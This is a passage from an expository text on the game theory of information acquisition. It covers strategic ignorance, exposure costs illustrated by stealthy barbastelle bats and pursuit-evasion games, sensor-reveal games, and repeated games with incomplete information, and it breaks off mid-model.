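A defender may also have to decide where to point sensors that the attacker can see. *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) models a tower that an enemy can attack from three directions. The defender divides a fixed amount of sensing among the three, and the attacker knows both this division and what the sensors report, an assumption the researchers call a worst case. The sensors never give false alarms, and silence is also informative. If the defender is certain to detect an attack from the north,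 silence means the attack is coming from another direction.

### Trades that information prevents

Buyers and sellers share an interest in making a deal but have opposed interests over the price. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how one side's knowledge can prevent deals in the used-car market. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a dealer and $12,000 to a customer, a bad car is worth $2,000 to the dealer and $4,000 to the customer, and the two kinds are equally common. If neither side can tell them apart, a car is worth an average of $6,000 to the dealer and $8,000 to the customer. They can trade at $7,000, and the dealer gains $1,000 on average.

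If the dealer can tell good cars from bad and the customer knows it, the customer will still pay no more than $8,000 for a car of unknown quality. The dealer won't sell a good car for that, so only bad cars are for sale, and the customer realises this. If bad cars sell for $3,000, the dealer gains $1,000 on half of the cars and nothing on the rest, so knowing more has halved his average gain.

Dealers address this problem by certifying cars and offering warranties, which give customers some of the information dealers have. As Wheeler notes, making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work. But sharing information doesn't always solve the problem. In Osborne's game, if Column told Row the state, Column would still prefer Right or Middle to Left, so Row would still play Top.

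News that reaches everyone at once can also prevent a useful deal, as Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose two neighbours know that exactly one of their plots has oil, and each plot is equally likely to have it. As in the drilling example, a well earns 100 if it finds oil and loses 40 if it is dry. Their permits are about to expire, so if both drill, they must do it at the same time. Both are risk-averse and value a sum of money at its square root, so an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only as much to them as 25 for certain.

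| What happens | What each neighbour gets | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|
| They agree to share profits, then both drill | 30 | 30 |
| A survey reveals where the oil is before they can agree | 100 or 0 | 25 |
| They agree to share profits, then a survey reveals where the oil is | 50 | 50 |

If the survey comes first, the neighbour with the oil no longer has a reason to share. Both would prefer no survey, even though a survey would save them the cost of a dry well. Hirshleifer makes the same point about markets. If the news can't help anyone produce more efficiently, risk-averse traders would pay an outsider not to announce it before they trade. If it can, they have to weigh that benefit against the lost insurance.

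The harm depends on when the news arrives. Hirshleifer thinks it more realistic to assume that people have already traded by then, in which case they have no such reason to avoid it. In the example, the neighbours do best if they agree to share first and find out afterwards.

In the same article, Hirshleifer shows that news can be worth much more to one person than to everybody. People in his model trade claims to next year's corn, and the harvest will be either good or bad. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can sell his claims to the harvest that won't happen and buy claims to the one that will. In the numerical example, this trade is worth as much to him as having 40% more corn in both years. If he also speculates on how prices will change when the news gets out, his gain is worth almost as much as doubling his corn. But if everyone is in the same position and learns the news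 together, prices adjust at once and nobody gains. People may therefore spend a lot on research that only moves wealth from one person to another.

### Being first or being right

In a race, gathering information can hurt a player even if no rival finds out. Suppose the prospector and a neighbour can drill into the same pool of oil. If there is oil, the first to drill earns 100 and the second earns 60. The neighbour is about to drill. The prospector can drill just before she does, or wait for a free survey that will show for certain whether there is oil.

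If he puts the chance of oil at p, drilling now is worth 140p − 40 and waiting is worth 60p, so he should drill now if p is above 0.5. At 0.6, for example, he expects 44 from drilling and 36 from waiting. Without the neighbour, waiting would be worth 60, so he would take the survey.

Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies what happens when both sides reason in this way. Two companies each research a technology such as self-driving cars. At any moment, a company can continue its research at a cost, start production, or give up for a payoff of 0. Production is profitable only if the technology works, and the first company to start earns more. Neither can see the other's research or decisions. Research sometimes produces conclusive proof that the technology works or that it doesn't. Proof tends to arrive sooner if the technology doesn't work, so a company that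 has found nothing gradually becomes more optimistic.

This is Wald's problem with a competitor. A company on its own would continue until its belief reached a fixed threshold. With a competitor, a predictable stopping time is a weakness, because the other company could start production just before it. In equilibrium, the companies therefore choose at random, in a way that depends on how optimistic they are at the start:

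- If they are very doubtful, each chooses at random whether to enter the race at all. There is also an equilibrium in which one gives up at once and the other does the research.
- If they are somewhat less doubtful, they do research for a while and then start production at a random time.
- If they are fairly optimistic, each chooses at random between starting production and giving up, without doing any research.

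The last of these remains an equilibrium even if research is free. Because each company chooses at random, the other knows it may already have started production. This reduces what the other could earn by doing research first, and so deters it from doing any. Each company is willing to give up and earn 0, so neither expects to earn more than 0. A single company with free research would expect a profit, so in this equilibrium competition eliminates the entire value of being able to do research.

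### Binding oneself not to look

If information would leave a player worse off, it seems he should promise not to learn it. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer's position. In *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013) tested the idea in an experiment where one person proposes a deal and another accepts or rejects it. Proposers whom the experimenters kept ignorant almost always got the option they liked best. Proposers who chose to be ignorant also benefited if the other person was unsure of their intentions.

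A promise not to look wouldn't be enough to help Column in Osborne's game. If he could look secretly and for free, he would, because knowing the state raises his payoff whether Row plays Top or Bottom. Row can work this out, so she plays Top and he gets 3e. Taneva and Wiseman (2021), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, assume that the other players see the decision not to look and that nobody can reverse it. They point out that unless both conditions hold, looking is never worse than not looking, just as for someone deciding alone.

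Column can do better by making it harder for himself to look in secret. Suppose a secret look reduces his payoff by c, Row knows this, and e is again 0.1. Before subtracting c, looking gains him 1 if Row plays Bottom and 0.1 if she plays Top. If c is between 0.1 and 1, both players must randomise in equilibrium. Column looks half the time, and his expected payoff is 2c.

| Cost to Column of a secret look | Column's expected payoff |
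|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |
| More than 1 | 2.0 |

A cost of up to 0.1 only hurts Row's opponent, because he looks anyway. Between 0.1 and 1, he looks half the time whatever the cost, but Row plays Bottom more often as the cost rises, so he does better overall. Above 1, he never looks, so he gets the full 2 without incurring the cost. He could create such a cost by publicly agreeing to a heavy penalty for looking, if someone could reliably enforce it.

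A player can also commit to staying uninformed by acting early. In an example from Taneva and Wiseman, a government agency wants to buy an internet service and publishes a report that shows which of two technical solutions it needs. If a small company reads the report, it will invest in the right solution and bid low. A large competitor expects this and also bids low, so the small company gets a payoff of 1. If the small company bids before it can read the report, it won't risk investing in the wrong solution, so it bids high. The large company can then safely bid high too, and both get 2. The agency, which wanted low bids and the right solution, gets 0 instead of 1.

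This benefit depends on the large company seeing that the small one hasn't read the report. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) shows how much ignorance can hurt a player when nobody sees it. In its model, a buyer doesn't know what an object is worth to her, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can learn as much as she likes before the seller names a price. The last case in the table comes from an earlier model by Roesler and Szentes, in which the seller sees which signal the buyer has chosen but not its result.

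| What the buyer learns | Price | Buyer's expected payoff | Seller's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| A partial signal, chosen in secret | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The same partial signal, chosen openly | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If learning costs even a tiny amount and is secret, the outcome is close to the second case. The buyer only needs to know whether the object is worth more than the price, so she won't pay to learn much else. The seller expects this and charges more than he would charge a fully informed buyer. If she chooses the same signal openly, the seller earns the same profit from a range of prices, and the figures are based on him picking the lowest. Choosing partial ignorance openly then earns her more than twice as much as full knowledge would, while choosing it in secret earns her less than a third as much.

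Even a credible commitment to stay uninformed can be a mistake, because the agent loses the chance to use the information. If e were 0.8 in Osborne's game, Column would get 2.4 if openly informed but only 2 if ignorant. A prospector who committed to not surveying his site would give up an expected gain of 16.4, or 11.4 after the survey fee, so he should commit only if his rivals' response to a survey would cost him more than 11.4.

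Some of the harm may fall on others, as it did on the agency. Taneva and Wiseman also mention drug company executives who avoid detailed trial results so that they can later deny having known of any danger. Being able to refuse information doesn't always help the players themselves. Someone who designs what the players learn, as the agency did with its report, may have to change it so that they are willing to look. Taneva and Wiseman find cases in which every player is worse off than if none could refuse.

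## When looking gives the observer away

If a rival notices the prospector's survey crew, she may try to get the site before he can drill. The survey then has an exposure cost as well as a fee. An exposure cost is the loss an agent expects because observing reveals its location, goals or existence to an opponent.

### A rival who notices the survey

Suppose that if the prospector orders the survey, the rival takes the site first with probability r. If he drills at once, she has no time to react, so drilling is still worth 2. Surveying was worth 18.4 before the fee, but he now gets that only if she stays away:

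(1 − r) × 18.4 − 5

This is more than 2 if r is below about 62%. The exposure cost is 18.4r, or 7.4 at r = 40%. That is more than the fee, but he should still order the survey.

A prospector who put the chance of oil at 0.5 could accept far less risk. He would expect 36 from surveying and 30 from drilling at once, so he should survey only if r is below about 3%. The survey adds less to his expected payoff, and he has more to lose if the rival gets there first.

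Unlike the fee, this cost depends on the opponent. Here r is the chance that the rival notices the crew multiplied by the chance that she then acts. She is less likely to notice the crew if she is far away. In Osborne's game, Row knew that Column had looked, whereas this rival may miss the crew or ignore it.

The prospector can also reduce his risk of exposure by using a quieter survey. Suppose one at the same price attracts no attention but is right only 70% of the time. It is worth 12.6 before the fee, and he should choose it over the 80% survey if r is above about 32%.

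The risk of losing the site grows with each survey. When surveys cost 2.5 each, ordering three was slightly better than ordering one. But if each survey also carries even an independent 2% chance of losing the site, ordering one is better, because the extra surveys improve the decision only a little and each puts the whole site at risk.

### Sonar and the barbastelle bat

A submarine can listen with passive sonar, or it can send out a pulse of sound with active sonar and wait for the echo. Active sonar can find quiet objects that passive sonar misses, but the pulse may also expose the submarine. Huang and Zhu (2021) use this example in *A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition* to illustrate a hidden drawback of observing.

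The sender is at a disadvantage because its pulse only has to travel one way to reach a listener, but has to come back as an echo to be useful to the sender. If nothing absorbed the sound, the pulse would weaken in proportion to the distance, and the echo from a small object in proportion to the square of the distance. A sender can exploit this by being quiet. If it makes its pulse a ninth as strong, others can hear it from only a ninth as far away, but it can still detect small objects a third as far away as before.

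Bats that hunt moths face the same problem, because many moths have ears that can hear bat calls. Goerlitz, ter Hofstede and colleagues (2010), in *An aerial-hawking bat uses stealth echolocation to counter moth hearing*, found that one species, the barbastelle, calls 10 to 100 times more faintly than other bats that catch insects in flight. They also recorded moths' nerve responses and used DNA from droppings to show that barbastelles eat mainly moths with ears. Seibert, Koblitz and colleagues (2015), in *Bidirectional Echolocation in the Bat Barbastella barbastellus*, used 16 microphones to measure how loud the calls are and calculated how far away a barbastelle can detect things. The table compares the barbastelle with Leisler's bat, which calls loudly.

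| | Leisler's bat | Barbastelle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the bat detects a large moth | 9 m | 3 m |
| Distance at which the moth's ear detects the bat | 33 m | 4 m |
| Distance at which the bat detects vegetation ahead | 23 m | 8 m |

The barbastelle detects moths from a third as far away as Leisler's bat does, but moths detect the barbastelle from only about an eighth as far away as they detect Leisler's bat. A moth still hears the barbastelle first, but the bat then has to fly only a metre closer to detect the moth. At 5.3 metres a second, the speed of barbastelles leaving their roosts, that takes about a fifth of a second.

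This stealth limits how much space a barbastelle can search. With a third of the range in every direction, it covers only about 1/27 of the volume. In a University of Bristol statement about the 2010 study, Goerlitz compares this to finding one's way in the dark with a lighter instead of a spotlight. The bat also risks losing track of the trees beneath it. Seibert and colleagues found that it alternates between two kinds of call, aimed about 70° apart, one upwards and probably through the nose, the other downwards and probably through the mouth. They suggest that it uses the upward calls mainly to find prey and the downward calls mainly to keep track of its surroundings.

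A barbastelle also adjusts its calls as it approaches a moth. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology's *How barbastelle bats trick moths* (2018), researchers hung moths from a fishing rod, with a tiny microphone just above each one. The bats detected the moths at about 1.6 metres, closer than the calculated 3 metres. The bats then lowered their calls by 4 decibels each time the distance halved. If they had kept calling at the same strength, the sound reaching the moth would have doubled with each halving, but it rose by only about a quarter. In the last metre, they lowered their calls by more than 6 decibels per halving, enough to stop the sound at the moth from rising.

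How much a bat loses by being heard depends on how the moth responds. Moths generally turn away slightly from faint, distant calls and fly erratically, or drop to the ground, when calls are loud and close. *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth* (Nakano and Mason, 2018) describes a species that flies erratically even in response to the quiet calls of distant bats. Calling softly would be less useful against a moth like that.

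Quiet calls may not have evolved for stealth in every species. Bats that pick prey off leaves or the ground also call quietly, and *Calibrated microphone array recordings reveal that a gleaning bat emits low-intensity echolocation* (2023) gives a different reason: loud echoes from the vegetation would drown out the faint ones from the prey. The case for stealth is stronger for the barbastelle, because it hunts in the air and eats almost nothing but moths.

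### A chase in which both sides see

Huang and Zhu model this problem as a game, which they call a pursuit-evasion-exposure-concealment game. A pursuer tries to get close to an evader, and both know where they start. Random disturbances then push them off course, and neither can see the other unless one of them accepts a penalty to look. When either player looks, both learn the exact positions and velocities.

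The pursuer wants to minimise a total made up of the squared distance between the players over time, plus penalties for its own steering and looking, minus penalties for the evader's steering and looking. The evader wants to maximise the same total, so the game is zero-sum.

Each player decides how to steer and when to look, and Huang and Zhu prove that these two problems separate. If the players could always see each other, each would steer by a fixed formula based on their relative position and velocity. When they can't, each uses the same formula with its best estimate of these. The estimate is exact just after a look. From then on, both players can predict the effects of the steering, because they know both formulas, but they can't predict the disturbances. The error is therefore the accumulated effect of the disturbances since the last look, and steering can't change it. A player would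 gain nothing by disturbing the process to learn about it, as the controllers that Feldbaum studied sometimes do. The players can therefore work out before the chase begins when to look.

In the simplest case, the loss to the pursuer per unit of time from not knowing the true position is

variance of the error × k² × (1/Rₚ − 1/Rₑ)

where k depends on how much the distance matters, and Rₚ and Rₑ are the costs of steering for the pursuer and the evader. A player with cheap steering is more manoeuvrable. The first term in the brackets is what the pursuer loses by steering on a wrong estimate. The second is what it gains because the evader is doing the same. A look removes both errors, so the second term measures the cost of exposure.

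In the paper's numerical example, Rₚ is 80% of Rₑ, so the second term is 80% of the first. Exposure therefore cancels 80% of the value a look would otherwise have for the pursuer.

The formula also shows why a less manoeuvrable player prefers to stay hidden. Accurate information is more useful to the player who can manoeuvre more. If that is the pursuer, a look by either side helps the pursuer on balance, so the evader should never look, even at no cost. If the two are equally manoeuvrable, the gains cancel out, and neither should look if looking has a cost. The model gives no useful answer when the evader is more manoeuvrable, because the total can grow without limit in a finite time.

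The pursuer should look continuously if looking carries no penalty. If each look does carry a penalty, suppose that never looking would lead to a loss of L from uncertainty. Looks with a total penalty above L would leave the pursuer worse off than not looking at all, so the number of looks shouldn't exceed L divided by the penalty per look. Huang and Zhu describe the best number as inversely proportional to the penalty, but the proof gives only this upper limit. In their simulations, cutting the penalty from 900 to 10 raised the number of looks from 2 to 25, far less than the 90-fold increase that inverse proportionality would give.

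If the chase goes on forever and the pursuer cares about its average cost, it should look at regular intervals. Every look resets the error to zero, and the error then grows in the same way as before. Since the pursuer faces the same problem after each look, it should wait the same time before the next one. For example, suppose the loss per unit of time is a × t when t units of time have passed since the last look. If the pursuer looks every T units at a price of c, its average cost is

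aT/2 + c/T

which is lowest when T = √(2c/a). If the price quadruples, the pursuer should wait twice as long. If the disturbances get stronger, a rises and it should look more often. The prospector's inspections of his pump followed the same logic. In a chase with a fixed end, the looks should still be spread out, but not exactly evenly.

Huang and Zhu also simulated six-second chases that began with the players about 104 units apart. When the pursuer couldn't look, it lost track of the evader and overshot. When it looked twice, after 2.06 and 3.87 seconds, it finished about 5 units away. With 25 looks, it almost reached the evader. When the disturbances had twice the variance, two looks were no longer enough. These are single runs, so they only illustrate the theory. Huang and Zhu conclude from them that a less manoeuvrable evader can still escape if it makes itself harder for the pursuer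 to observe, so stealth technology matters most for slow or clumsy vehicles.

### A pursuer under fire

In that game, the only harm a look can do is to help the evader steer. La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, add the danger that the evader shoots back. The players move around a flat, bounded map at constant speeds. At any step, the pursuer can query a control unit for the evader's position, which also reveals its own position to the evader. The reported positions contain some random error. The evader then fires, and eliminates the pursuer with probability

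2^(−distance / shooting radius)

The pursuer wins if it gets close enough to the evader. Otherwise, the chase ends when the evader shoots the pursuer or time runs out. The risk is 50% at a distance of one shooting radius, 25% at two and about 3% at five. The evader can't make queries.

The game also isn't zero-sum. The pursuer gains reward for a capture and loses reward for taking time, steering, hitting the edge of the map and being shot by the evader. The evader tries to avoid capture for as long as possible, but gets no reward for hitting the pursuer.

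La Gatta and colleagues know of no exact solution, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their system, SHADOW, has one part that steers, one that decides when to query, and one that predicts where the evader is and how uncertain that prediction is. The evader uses the same system without the query part. They trained the players for 20,000 episodes and tested them on another 500. The table shows how several pursuers performed against the SHADOW evader.

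| Pursuer | Wins | Shot | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never queries | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Queries at random | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Queries every 10 steps | 26.4% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Queries every 30 steps | 54.6% | 43.9% | 1.5% |
| Queries every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Queries every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| P-DQN, a learned policy | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| LIAM, a learned policy | 57.0% | 42.8% | 0.2% |
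| SHADOW | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

The random pursuer was more likely to query when the risk was low, but it still queried in about half of all steps, so small risks added up. At five shooting radii, a single query is fairly safe, but twenty carry a 47% chance of being hit.

SHADOW won 4.4 percentage points more often than the best regular schedule. La Gatta and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but if we treat the 500 episodes for each pursuer as independent, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. SHADOW has a clearer advantage in that nobody has to choose a query interval for it. Querying every 40 steps did well, but querying every 50 cut the win rate by more than half, because the evader had time to get out of reach between queries.

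The evader hit SHADOW less often than it hit the 40-step schedule, even though SHADOW queried in 17% of steps and the schedule in only about 3%. SHADOW tended to query from further away, with an average distance of 0.24 at the last query, compared with 0.21 for the schedule. A fixed schedule ignores distance, so it sometimes requires a query when the evader is close.

Whether SHADOW is the best of these policies depends on how bad it is to be shot. If a capture is worth 1, running out of time is worth 0 and being shot is worth −x, SHADOW has a higher expected payoff than P-DQN only when x is below about 0.73. P-DQN captures the evader less often but is rarely shot. La Gatta and colleagues note that SHADOW could learn a safer policy if its training rewards put more weight on survival. A barbastelle loses only a meal if a moth hears it, so it can take more risks than a pursuer that might be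 destroyed.

The results also depend on how the evader was trained. SHADOW won 60% of the time against an evader trained with MultiHead PPO, 37% against one trained with P-DQN and 29% against one trained with LIAM. Regular querying won 32% against the LIAM evader. That difference is too small to show that regular querying is better, but SHADOW's advantage had clearly disappeared.

The evader also fires every time it learns where the pursuer is. La Gatta and colleagues think this is reasonable if the evader has plenty of ammunition. Always firing makes the danger of a query a fixed function of distance, which the pursuer can learn. An evader that could hold its fire might wait for the pursuer to come closer, and the pursuer would also have to guess its intentions. The simulations also leave out obstacles, height and teams of pursuers.

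### What a query is worth

La Gatta and colleagues propose a measure of how much a query is worth to a pursuer, based on a hypothetical fee for each query on top of the danger. Their measure, the critical information acquisition cost, is the highest fee at which there is still an equilibrium where the pursuer's expected payoff is at least zero.

Finding that fee would mean solving the game again for every possible fee, so they use a simpler figure:

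expected payoff when queries have no fee / expected number of queries

If the pursuer expects a payoff of 100 and makes five queries, for example, it could pay 20 for each and still break even. In a zero-sum game, this break-even price is provably never higher than the critical cost, because the pursuer could keep to its old plan and pay the fees. The proof doesn't cover the simulated game, which isn't zero-sum.

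This measure divides the pursuer's whole payoff by the number of queries, while the value of information counts only what the queries add to the payoff. If the pursuer could expect 100 with five queries and 40 without any, the queries would add 60, or 12 each instead of 20. The measure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether one more query would be worthwhile.

It is still useful for comparing versions of the same game. La Gatta and colleagues made versions in which one player, the other, or both lacked the part that predicts the opponent's position.

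| Who predicts the opponent's position | Worth of a query to the pursuer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 31.5 |
| Only the pursuer | 52.1 |
| Only the evader | 13.1 |
| Both | 42.3 |

A pursuer that can predict the evader's movements gets more from each query, because the information stays useful for longer. When the evader made no predictions, adding prediction to the pursuer raised its win rate from 47% to 62% and reduced its queries from 24% to 15% of steps. Prediction also helps the evader, because each query gives away more if the evader can work out where the pursuer will go afterwards.

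Memory had an even larger effect. A query was worth 8.2 when neither player could remember earlier steps, 66.0 when only the pursuer could, and 0.4 when only the evader could. Two pursuers with the same sensor and the same risk of being shot can therefore gain very different amounts from using the sensor, depending on which players can remember earlier steps.

### When a look is worth the risk

A pursuer can judge a single query in the same way as the prospector judges a survey. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning if it queries and survives, and a 45% chance if it stays silent. If being shot is no worse than failing to catch the evader, it should query if

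(1 − risk) × 0.60 > 0.45

The risk of being shot must be below 25%, so the pursuer must be more than two shooting radii away. If being shot were as bad as a capture is good, the risk would have to be below about 9% and the distance at least 3.4 shooting radii.

An agent therefore has more reason to look when it is far from its adversary. SHADOW roughly followed this pattern, querying less often and from further away when La Gatta and colleagues increased the shooting radius, while P-DQN, LIAM and MultiHead PPO showed no clear change. The effect was weak, however, as the shooting radius explained only about 3% of the variation in how often SHADOW queried and 7% of the variation in the distance from which it queried.

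Even when nobody is shooting, distance can protect an observer by making it harder to locate. In *Adversarial Information Acquisition*, Schlotfeldt, Atanasov and Pappas simulated two robots that each tried to locate the other while staying hard to locate. The moving robot could measure only distance, and the stationary one only direction. The moving robot first went far away, then concentrated on locating the other. A five-degree error by the stationary robot misplaces the moving one by about 0.9 metres at ten metres, but by 7 metres at eighty. The moving robot could retreat without losing accuracy because its sensor worked equally well at any distance. The barbastelle can't do this, because the echoes it needs get weaker with distance.

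Looking also becomes more worthwhile as uncertainty grows. If the pursuer's chance of winning without a query falls from 45% to 30% as its last sighting gets older, the acceptable risk rises from 25% to 50%, and the pursuer can query from one shooting radius away. In the experiments, SHADOW's estimate of its own uncertainty rose over the steps before a query, but showed no such trend before other steps.

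In the first 7,500 training episodes, the pursuer learned to avoid being shot by making fewer queries. The evader then learned to escape, and the pursuer often ran out of time. After about 14,500 episodes, the pursuer's win rate settled above 60%, although it queried no more often than before. The improvement came with a change in the timing of its queries, which settled at an average of about 30 steps apart.

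When an agent has a poor model of its opponent, its uncertainty grows faster, so it has to look more often. This is why the pursuer that couldn't predict the evader queried in 24% of steps. Each query was also less useful, so the pursuer took more risks for a worse result. Learning to predict an opponent, which the opponent can't detect, can therefore substitute for looking.

Speed seems to matter less directly. La Gatta and colleagues found no clear relationship between the players' relative speeds and SHADOW's win rate, but queries were worth more to SHADOW when the evader was faster. This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and Zhu's conclusion that less manoeuvrable players should hide. A faster opponent may not be more manoeuvrable in their sense, and the player who hides in their game is the evader, who wants the pursuer to stay ignorant. A slow pursuer, by contrast, is unlikely to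 catch the evader without looking.

### Silence as a clue

Staying hidden can also give information away. Ships broadcast their position, mainly for safety, and conservation groups use this signal to detect illegal fishing, because a fishing boat follows a different path from a cargo ship. A captain can switch the signal off, but doing so makes the authorities suspicious.

Hespanha and Garagić model this choice in *Sensor-Reveal Games*. An attacker decides whether to do something illegal and which sensor the defender will see. The defender sees that sensor's reading, then decides whether to accuse the attacker. Hespanha and Garagić derive formulas for the equilibrium. Only the sensors' rates of false alarms and missed detections matter, however complicated the sensors are.

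For example, suppose illegal fishing gains a captain 1 and being caught costs him 2. The authorities think a false accusation is as bad as a missed crime. With the signal on, they judge correctly 90% of the time whether a boat is fishing illegally. With it off, they have only satellite images and judge correctly 60% of the time. The formulas then give:

| | Signal on | Signal off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the captain fishes illegally | 10% | 40% |
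| Chance that the authorities act on an alarm | 56% | 83% |
| Chance that they catch him if he does | 50% | 50% |

If the signal is off, the authorities have worse evidence but are more willing to act on it. They catch an illegal fisher half the time whether it is on or off, which makes his expected penalty equal to his gain. The captain gains nothing by turning the signal off, and rescuers could no longer use it to find him, so he should leave it on.

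This assumes that false alarms don't help the captain. An attacker who benefits from them, perhaps because they waste the defender's time, has a reason to choose a sensor that produces many. Hespanha and Garagić see the same problem in computer security, where an intruder may be able to switch off some of the programs that record activity, but others may reveal that those programs have stopped recording.

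The formulas also require the defender to know what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Hespanha and Garagić avoid this requirement with fictitious play, in which the defender keeps a running average of what the attacker has done with each sensor and chooses the best response to it. If both sides do this, their behaviour converges to an equilibrium. But the method needs a record of what attackers did, and the authorities may never learn what a boat was doing while its signal was off.

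## How to use knowledge without revealing it

An agent that gathers information in secret can still give itself away later by acting on what it has learned. Information is valuable because it changes the agent's choices, and an opponent may notice those changes.

Suppose an employee of a survey company offers to sell the prospector its confidential results for ten sites, one a month. Each site has the same odds and payoffs as his own, and the surveys are 80% accurate. One result is worth 16.4 to him, so all ten are worth 164 if he can use them freely. Positive results are safe to use, because he would have drilled anyway. But each time he walks away after a negative result, the company has more reason to suspect a leak. If it will find the leak once he has walked away from three sites, he avoids only three bad wells, saving about 26.5 each. The offer is then worth about 79, and he should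 accept only if the price is lower.

### An advantage that one move gives away

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), the theory began with their reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two players repeat a zero-sum game, and only one of them knows the payoffs.

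*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates the model with two small games. A fair coin toss decides which one the players face, and only the row player learns the result. They then play that game repeatedly, moving at the same time in each round. After each round they see each other's moves, but the column player doesn't see the payoffs. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

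| | Game A, Left | Game A, Right | Game B, Left | Game B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they play only once, he should choose Top in game A and Bottom in game B. His opponent has to pick a column without knowing the game, so he wins half the time and his expected payoff is 1/2.

If they play forever, this plan works only in the first round. If she sees him play Top, she can infer that they are playing game A and choose Right from then on. If she sees him play Bottom, she can choose Left. Either way, he gets 0 in every later round.

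He could instead ignore what he knows and toss a coin between Top and Bottom each round. He would then win one round in four on average, whichever column she chose, and in the long run he can't do better. But he could have done as well without knowing the game, so in the long run the knowledge is worth nothing to him.

If both players know which round is the last, the informed player can keep his secret until then and use it in that round. Over ten rounds, this raises his average payoff from 0.25 to 0.275. The advantage shrinks as the game gets longer. Renault's proof implies that the average payoff the informed player can guarantee over T rounds exceeds 0.25 by at most 1/√T, a limit of 0.1 for a hundred rounds.

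### How much to reveal

Let p be the probability the opponent gives to game A, and let u(p) be what the informed player can guarantee in one round if he ignores his knowledge. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p). Aumann and Maschler proved that, in general, the long-run value of the game at belief p is the height at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. To draw the smallest one above u, we start with u's graph and stretch straight lines across any dips.

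The informed player can reach this height by choosing his first move at random, with odds that depend on which game it is. Her belief then shifts to one of several values. These must average to her prior, just as the prospector's posteriors did, but he can produce any set of beliefs with that average. If he ignores his knowledge from then on, he earns u at her new belief. The most he can earn this way is the highest average of u over beliefs that average to the prior, which is the height of the concave function.

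He can't do better because her belief can't keep changing forever. Its average stays the same, which limits its total expected squared change, so it must eventually settle down. After that, his moves hardly depend on what he knows. This argument assumes that she knows his strategy, which she needs to work out what his moves imply. Renault also describes a strategy for her, based on a method of Blackwell's, that holds him to the same long-run payoff even if she doesn't know his.

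In the example, u is already concave, so revealing anything only hurts him. If he moved her belief from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4, he would earn 3/16 a round instead of 1/4.

Sometimes the informed player should reveal everything he knows. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives an example in which he gets 1 anywhere in the top row of game A and anywhere in the bottom row of game B. He can choose the row that gives him 1 every time. His opponent soon learns which game they are playing, but neither of her columns reduces his payoff.

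Revealing part of the truth can also be best, as in another of Renault's examples:

| | A, Left | A, Middle | A, Right | B, Left | B, Middle | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the opponent knows which game they are playing, she can keep the informed player's payoff at 0 by choosing Middle in game A or Left in game B. If he ignores his knowledge, she can choose Right, which gives him an average payoff of 0.

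He does better by picking one row at the start and playing it every round. He picks Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. If she sees Top, her belief in game A rises to 3/4. She then loses 3 a round on average if she plays Left, and 1 if she plays Middle or Right. If she sees Bottom, the same is true with Left and Middle swapped. He therefore gets at least 1 a round on average, because she still can't tell which column suits the game, and Right is no longer safe now that she thinks one game is more likely.

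| Long-run payoff per round | Reveal everything | Ignore the knowledge | Best plan | Value of knowing the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winning cell | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One winning row | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the best plan's payoff minus what he could get if neither player knew the game. The theorem concerns average payoffs, but *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the informed player can guarantee the same amount, up to an arbitrarily small margin, under many other ways of evaluating long-run payoffs.

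In all three games, the opponent sees every move. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers opponents who see only signals. The informed player can then use his knowledge without revealing it, as long as each signal has the same probability in every state. In the original example, if the opponent never saw which row was played, the informed player could pick the right row every time and earn 1/2 a round, double what he earns when his moves are visible.

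### Staying below a threshold of suspicion

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the opponent has to keep playing, but real opponents can often end the relationship, as a company does when it dismisses a dishonest employee. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, models an opponent who leaves for good once she becomes too suspicious. In each round, the informed player guesses what she has done. He always knows the answer but can guess wrong on purpose. He scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and he discounts each later round by a factor d.

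She thinks he has some fixed chance of guessing correctly, but she isn't sure what it is. Her suspicion is her estimate of that chance:

suspicion = (a + correct guesses) / (a + b + all guesses)

Here a and b describe her initial belief, and she starts as if she had already seen him guess correctly a times and miss b times. She leaves as soon as her suspicion exceeds a threshold c.

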